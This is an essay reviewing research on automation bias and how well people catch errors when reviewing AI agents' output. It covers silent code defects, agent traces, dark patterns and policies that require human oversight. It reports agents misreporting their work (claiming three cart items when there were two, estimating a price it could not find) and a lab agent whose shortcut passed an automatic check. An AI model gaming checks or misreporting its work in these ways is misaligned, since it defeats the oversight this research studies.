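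A reviewer may be prone to automation bias even with a single request on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey associated complacency with doing several tasks at once, but Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting heart traces.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

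| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI system, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate. The table compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Even with a correct suggestion, they gave the wrong rating about a fifth of the time, so they did not simply copy it.

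Researchers have since repeated this kind of test with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either correct model advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors scored 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which evidently didn't protect them completely. But this trial also lacked a group without advice, so some of the gap may have arisen because the second group received less correct advice, not because the errors misled them.

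A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did measure unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, and that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. This is better evidence of harm from wrong advice, but it still doesn't show whether the professionals gave the advice more weight than it deserved.

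Results from real consultations are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps prepare patients' visits to specialists. Software did no better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

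The trial's researchers regard the similarity of the notes as compelling evidence against the idea that the doctors copied AI output directly. It does make wholesale copying unlikely. But it doesn't show how the doctors would have reacted to a wrong assessment, and comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few errors that the doctors accepted.

### A mark of five out of ten

If people also accept wrong answers from colleagues, a study of wrong AI advice may be measuring anchoring rather than deference to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the two effects in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving people the same wrong answer under different labels.

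Researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check the mark proposed for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the exercise's five parts were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, which deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one part right, which deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

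A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would be 3 points below the fair mark. Teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Statistical adjustment raised the difference to 0.30 points, the basis of the published figure of 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

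Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed AI had given them, but most of the remaining error also occurred with a colleague's mark. Anchoring may explain much of this error, because teachers' own marks clustered around the proposed mark. The experiment can't measure exactly how much, since every teacher saw a proposed mark.

The teachers generally rated the AI less favourably than the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Goulas and colleagues calculate that views of the AI's ability and responsibility explain more than half of the effect for harsh marks. However, the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

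Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a reviewer might be less likely to reverse an agent's decision when it wrongly refuses a refund than when it wrongly grants one. This is a guess based on a survey experiment that involved no real student and gave €0.50 to charity for each teacher who took part.

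### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they report three experiments with 1,372 people, who tried to solve reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

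In the first experiment, people with the assistant did 25 percentage points better than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after wrong answers. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback in a later experiment did not eliminate the pattern.

The study included an unaided group, which the radiology experiment lacked. Its participants also had all the evidence they needed, because anyone can check such a puzzle with a little arithmetic. If people reacted the same way whatever the assistant's overall accuracy, using it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(15 + 25)). Following such an assistant may therefore be a good way to solve puzzles, but it is a bad way to review answers. A reviewer has to find the cases where the machine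 is wrong, and in those cases people did worse with the assistant than they would have alone.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes how such a habit might develop. In his research, people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures in this opinion piece, but the radiology experiment also began with a run of correct suggestions.

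### People who reject good advice

People can also give a machine too little weight. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen the model outperform the human.

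This result is compatible with automation bias. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, but a reviewer who approves a bad merge may never hear about it. The study's participants also had to choose between two forecasters, while Ana only has to click to approve a finished answer. After one bad merge that everyone at the company talks about, she might well start rejecting good ones.

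Professionals sometimes undervalue AI even without a memorable failure. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying two related miss rates as if they were independent. When a doctor and the AI agree about the same scan, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate opinions would give.

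*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether officials defer to algorithms. Participants made a decision about school teachers' jobs after receiving a prediction about the teachers. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in any experiment, including one with 1,345 civil servants.

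The second experiment did show *selective adherence*. Its 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to detect fraud in childcare benefits.

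These results are good evidence that people don't automatically obey whatever a computer produces. They don't show that participants gave the advice the right weight, because participants may have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert. Selective adherence is also harder to notice than general deference. Suppose an agent flags customers as possible fraudsters, and a reviewer overrules half of its mistakes. That average may look acceptable even if the reviewer overrules nearly all the mistakes about customers from wealthy districts and hardly any about those from poor ones.

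Laux and Ruschemeier warn that attempts to prevent automation bias may lead people to systematically discount good output, harming both the organisation and the people it makes decisions about. If the merging agent is wrong in 2% of cases and a distrustful clerk who ignores it is wrong in 6%, the clerk makes three times as many errors as the agent would.

### When expertise helps

Knowing the work seems to help reviewers reject wrong answers because an expert can reach an answer without the machine. When the machine's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in the mammography study rated more than twice as many cases correctly as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of them wrong.

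Expertise may help less when the machine gives no warning and the expert has no reason to start thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Long practice with reliable equipment might teach people to assume that nothing is wrong when they get no warning.

Familiarity with technology may not help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. According to Monash Business School, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from AI. A company that picks its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing people who are less likely to challenge the AI.

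General warnings have modest effects. In the experiment that compared students alone and in pairs, Skitka also varied what the 144 participants learned before the simulated flight. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the groups differed in how many they followed:

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| That they could check the aid | 3.84 |
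| That they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| How people tend to make omission and commission errors, and that they must check | 2.59 |

Only the last group made significantly fewer commission errors, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error. These results partly contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about training, since explaining the specific errors did reduce commission errors.

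*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested a warning about AI mistakes in a classification task. Of the people warned, 93% later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. People who accepted more of the AI's biased advice also tended to find it more helpful, so asking reviewers how helpful they find an AI system is a poor way to check whether they catch its errors.

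Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a single cause, a person who trusts too much, and so encourages companies to retrain staff or change procedures. When a machine doesn't flag an error, people may miss it for several reasons, and training doesn't address all of them. If Ana misses a bad merge because the screen hides the birth dates, a course on automation bias won't help her.

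### Accountability and explanations

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a flight simulator, holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference.

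Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Professional pilots also already know that their decisions matter, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may have added little. At the mail-order company, accountability is more likely to help if Ana currently believes that nobody will trace a bad merge back to her.

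The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs of a problem when those signs had never appeared. A reviewer's honest account of why she approved something may therefore include evidence she never saw. If the company wants to know what Ana relied on, it should record which documents she opened.

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though they are meant to help a reviewer judge it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They found that explanations could reinforce misplaced trust if they were too technical, too demanding or too simple. Less experienced professionals who knew little about AI were particularly at risk. The review links automation bias to several factors, including expertise and how hard an answer is to verify, so it gives little support to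 any single remedy.

The effort of checking explains some of the mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them is easier than doing the task alone and people have a reason to care about the result.

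In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to show that the effort of checking an AI's answer affects whether people accept a wrong one. An AI system suggested an exit, which was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. In easy mazes, where they could find the way themselves, the explanation made little difference.

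By this reasoning, "same name, same address, so probably the same person" is a poor explanation for a merge. It sounds sensible, and the mother and daughter do share a name and address, but Ana would have to open two order forms to see that their birth dates differ. If ordinary software copied both birth dates from the forms onto her screen, she could reject the merge in seconds.

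## What happens when people review an agent's work

Putting both birth dates on the screen should help Ana if she makes the same kinds of mistakes as the students, pilots and radiologists in these experiments. Almost none of them reviewed an agent's work, so using their results to advise the mail-order company depends on an argument:

1. People who monitor or check machines make known errors under known conditions.
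2. People who review an agent's work do so under those conditions.
3. Therefore, people who review an agent's work will make the same errors.

### Whether the operator research carries over

The evidence about operators is strong for the prevalence effect, but studies disagree about skill loss and about how well people cope when automation fails. The conditions that produce these errors are also less well known than the errors themselves. For example, psychologists still dispute what causes the vigilance decrement, so nobody can be sure that the same cause is present when people review an agent's work.

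Reviewing an agent's work shares some conditions with operators' work. Correct merges far outnumber wrong ones, the agent presents a finished answer, and there is often too much to read. But there are also differences. A student in the flight simulator had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone, but Ana has no gauge to show her that two customers are different people. The simulator had a short list of possible events, while a program can be wrong in ways nobody has thought of. An agent also gives reasons in fluent English instead of just showing a number as a gauge does. And the person who set the task may change their mind about what they want while the agent is working.

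Some differences favour the reviewer, who can usually take as long as necessary, open the files and run tests. Others make the job harder, because without an alarm the reviewer has to work out what to test, and a good explanation may make testing seem unnecessary. Reviewers may also make errors that operators never had the chance to make. These can't be predicted from the argument, so the only way to find out whether they happen is to watch people review agents.

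### Silent defects in working code

The closest test so far is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which began with interviews with 12 regular users of AI. Some deliberately skipped checks on low-stakes work, while others realised only later that they had checked too little. One had been accepting an AI's output until it cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

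The main experiment tested whether people find errors without a warning. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks, such as calculating what each member of a club owes. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no warning and passes the visible checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants.

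Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the automatic checks before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions.

One recording was unusable, which left 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants resolved 28 of the defects (39%) and missed or failed to fix the other 43. In 34 of those cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

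The reviewers were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. A manager would have learned very little by asking how sure they were, and more by asking how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect but not the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they resolved. But these ratings are useful only for comparing reviews by the same person, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others.

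Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Successful reviews probably took longer partly because people who found a defect also had to fix it and test the result, so five more minutes would not necessarily have been enough to find the missed defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing in successful reviews (62% compared with 43%), which suggests that they did more reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

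### Where the reviews broke down

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the member should then owe nothing.

By combining participants' messages, tests and edits, Dissanayake and colleagues worked out how far each review got. The 43 failures divide as follows:

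| Where the review stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

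In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of all 71 attempts, including most of these 29, so a record of their activity would have made nearly all of them look conscientious. One participant ran the supplied tests along with the required checks and explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect.

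The five people who exposed a defect without recognising it were in a similar position to Ana when she had two different birth dates in front of her. But they may have misread the result rather than trusted the agent over it.

The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing error, but only one resolved an error in a timetable program. The program was supposed to combine overlapping classes, but it also combined classes when one ended the minute the next began. Confidence on this task averaged 4.08, close to the overall average of 4.13. A different set of six defects could have given a very different figure, so the 39% is not a general catch rate for silent defects.

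Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier evidence that knowing the work protects reviewers from error better than knowing the technology does.

The experiment shows that people miss silent defects in an agent's code, but it doesn't show that they miss them because an agent wrote it. Programmers also miss defects in each other's work, and the experiment had no comparison group that reviewed the same code believing a colleague had written it.

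### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Participants improved during the session. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done.

Participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better. The share of attempts that included a test specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which the participant recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Average confidence barely changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, and a reviewer at work rarely has that reason to be suspicious.

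A visible failure seemed to help participants resolve silent defects for only a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A failure may make reviewers more careful until a single success relaxes them again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between.

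There are two more reasons for doubt. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the benefit of a visible failure had worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. The paper also reports that participants resolved 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 defects, but the resolved defects in the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and a simple test would no longer find a significant difference.

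### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

Participants in the programming experiment could test the code by running it. An answer an agent finds on the web is harder to test, so reviewers tend to look at how the agent found it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review at Microsoft Research. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

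In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a statement in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

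Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged finished answers, most of which were wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
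|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers, but each display came with different questions, so its questions may have been harder.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". This reasoning is persuasive because people judge each other's work the same way, and someone with a foolish plan will probably get a bad result.

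But a sensible plan is weak evidence that an answer is right if the agent also plans sensibly when it gets the answer wrong. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its plan looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable plan lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to about 29%. In the aquarium task, a flowchart would have included the box "find the youth price" whether the agent had found the price or made it up. The plan "find records with the same name, compare addresses, merge" describes both a correct merge and the mistaken merge of a mother's and daughter's records.

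Reviewing an overview of an agent's process can reveal steps that the agent left out, but it rarely reveals steps that the agent did badly. One participant rejected an answer that depended on reviews by parents because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

People also struggled without the overview. With the list of requirements and assumptions, they returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text with links. They took the longest with the list, nearly nine minutes per question on average.

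### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the plain trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. (The counts in this table follow from the paper's percentages and averages.)

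| | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found the same number of errors with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the plain trace to 77% with the new display, entirely because of two correct answers that participants rejected with the plain trace. They took about 15% less time to find an error with the new display, but the sample was so small that the 95% interval for this effect includes zero.

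The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a company could have sent the less confident approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The size of the rise in confidence about wrong answers is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from almost nothing to a very large effect.

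The green ticks may have contributed, as the researchers suspect. The researchers prepared the display by hand and based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The reviewer then saw the same mistake in both the trace and what looked like a check of the trace.

Hossain and colleagues built their consequence screen from recorded events instead of the agent's description of them. Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that screen than with the full log. The Brier score, which measures the gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.143 with the screen and 0.164 with the log. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the source of the summary made the difference.

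Participants in the third Microsoft study also tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. They missed errors elsewhere, so a wrong answer could pass every check they made.

### When the reviewer's standard changes

The red zone on a flight simulator gauge is fixed, but the Microsoft participants often did not know exactly what a right answer would be until they saw one.

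The aquarium charges different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this, and they wanted to use different figures: the average price, the highest price and the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less. In another task, the agent found five of the six tuna recipes on a website. The participant saw that one was missing but thought five were "probably good enough". Other participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu or asked for a different table after getting the first.

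These changes are not necessarily mistakes, since a person who sees the prices may realise for the first time that the family will only go at weekends. But a person may also lower their standard to fit what the agent delivered, which would be a form of anchoring. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards unless somebody recorded what the person wanted at the start.

The agent's assumptions were not stable either. On the aquarium's website, visitors have to tick a box to get the residents' price, and the agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents. A children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the family were residents. It seems to have taken whichever price was easiest to reach. A reviewer who checked only that the price matched the website would approve both answers.

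Changing standards also make reviewer error harder to measure, because a miss rate requires agreement about what counts as an error. The second and third Microsoft studies therefore used questions with definite answers. But during the second study, the researchers found that "insufficient information" was a defensible answer to some questions they had intended as yes-or-no. The mail-order company could have the same problem, because it may not decide whether a woman's private account and her firm's account belong to one customer until the agent proposes merging them.

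### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

A reviewer who follows an agent's steps may also stop looking at everything else. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, for the CHI 2026 conference) tested this with *dark patterns*, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box that lets a company share the customer's data.

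The researchers built 16 imitation websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, or skip a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

According to the paper's text, supervising the agent helped people avoid the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table of results shows that they did better in only ten, equally well in four and worse in two. When the dark pattern was boxes ticked in advance, 80% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 33% of people working alone. But only 25% of supervisors avoided registering unnecessarily for an account, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points.

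Overall, people did better with the agent than without it, which seems to contradict the bleaker research on human operators. The agent probably accounts for much of the improvement. In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those same five, where the agent left the decision to a person. They avoided them at rates between 25% and 82%, compared with at least 91% for each of the others. People working alone also found these five difficult, and supervisors did better than they did on four of them.

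Supervisors also avoided some dark patterns by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This was often sensible, but every website contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how many harmless tasks they would have abandoned.

Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. The interviews help explain this small difference. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunnelling*. It does the customer no harm if what they miss is a misleading advertisement for a product the agent ignored, but it matters if the agent chose the wrong product and the better one was next to it.

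The screen made supervision harder. It showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researchers whether that was correct.

### Operator errors in agent review

These experiments partly support the argument from operator research. People who review agents do miss errors that trigger no warning and approve wrong answers. But none of the experiments compared how people review identical work when it is attributed to an agent or to a colleague, so they can't show how much of this is due to trust in machines.

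Errors were also more common in these experiments than in ordinary agent review. Half the answers or requests were bad in the third Microsoft study and in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues. In the programming experiment, two thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, and in the study of dark patterns every website was manipulative. If the prevalence effect applies to reviewing agents' work, reviewers on the job will do worse than these participants.

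In the table, "shown" means people reviewing agents made the error in at least one experiment. "Suggested" means some results point to the error but have another plausible explanation. "Untested" means neither these four works nor Anthropic's experiment with permission requests tested for it.

| Operators' error | In agent review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an error that triggers no warning | Shown | Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues |
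| Approving a wrong answer or action | Shown | Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Making either mistake because a machine did the work | Untested | No experiment compared an agent's work with identical work under a person's name |
| Checking too little because the machine usually works (complacency) | Suggested | In 29 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants tested nothing specific to the task, but some thought the stakes were low |
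| Losing track of what the machine is doing | Suggested | Thirteen of 22 supervisors had to guess the agent's reasons in the study by Tang and colleagues, but it did not test how well they understood the task |
| Missing more errors as time passes | Suggested | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but these were different people, and participants in the programming experiment improved |
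| Missing a larger share of errors when errors are rare | Untested | No experiment varied how common errors were |
| Losing the skill to do the work | Untested | One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt "rusty" at coding, but nobody measured skill over time |
| Checking less because someone else also checks | Untested | Participants reviewed alone |

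## Measuring and reducing reviewer error

In the programming experiment, reviewers failed to resolve 61% of the silent defects and were usually confident that the code was right. A company with reviewers like these may think its agent's mistakes are under control when they aren't. Some critics argue that rules requiring human review make this more likely.

### The charge of false assurance

The best-known version of the argument comes from Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Combined with other authors' work on blame and on agents, the argument is:

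1. People cannot reliably catch the errors of the systems they review.
2. A rule that requires review nevertheless persuades organisations and the public that a flawed system is safe to use.
3. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the people who designed, bought or deployed it.
4. Therefore, the rule can leave people less protected than they would be without it.

Green supports the first premise with research on automation bias and experience in government. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from an algorithm's advice, but typically by detaining people it had recommended for release. Green acknowledges some evidence against the premise from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child-welfare algorithm overrode many of its errors.

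Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The premise is weaker for agents because some of their work can be checked, as when Ana checks a birth date. However, people also missed many errors in the experiments where they could run the agent's code or open its trace.

The second premise is about what organisations would do without the rule. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns about the program and relied on judges to use their discretion. Neither measure made the program more accurate. The court also upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out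 that a score can improve decisions only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use one that never changes a decision.

Review could do harm in this way if, for example, the mail-order company will use the merging agent only if it causes lasting harm in at most 1 run in 2,000. Without a reviewer, the risk would be 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 in 200, so the company would have to improve its backups or leave the work to clerks. Instead it appoints Ana, assumes that she catches 90% of errors, and calculates a risk of 1 in 2,000. She actually catches 60%, so the risk is 1 in 500. Her reviews cut the risk by more than half, but if the clerks would have done better than 1 in 500, customers are worse off than if the company had never used the agent.

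*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

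Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they received most of the blame although other people had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the "moral crumple zone" she describes protects the technology at the operator's expense. Her cases are famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens.

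Green gives an example closer to reviewing. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users of AI agents need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and a chance to intervene. Builders mostly provide the chance to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. In one example, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user could have paused the team at any time but would have had trouble knowing when.

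### What people add

Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary, because an agent has to decide how to pursue a goal and may choose a way that its user would not accept.

In a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

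This is the reverse of the aquarium task, where a sensible plan led to a wrong answer. Software could have caught the shortcut given a written rule that every fly must count. The researchers could catch it without that rule because they knew which methods their field accepts. Ana may similarly know that a customer has a daughter. A person can also have the authority to accept the remaining risk and be held accountable for that decision.

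None of this refutes the first premise, because knowing what the company wants doesn't keep Ana attentive. But the company can test her, which answers the second premise. If it knows that she catches 60% of errors, it won't use 90% in its calculation. Green calls the limits of human review an open empirical question and expects that some improvement is possible. If a system needs frequent overriding, he advises improving it or no longer using it. The charge of false assurance is therefore strongest against rules that require a reviewer but no evidence of what the reviewer catches.

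### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent rule of this kind. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The merging agent would probably not be one. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

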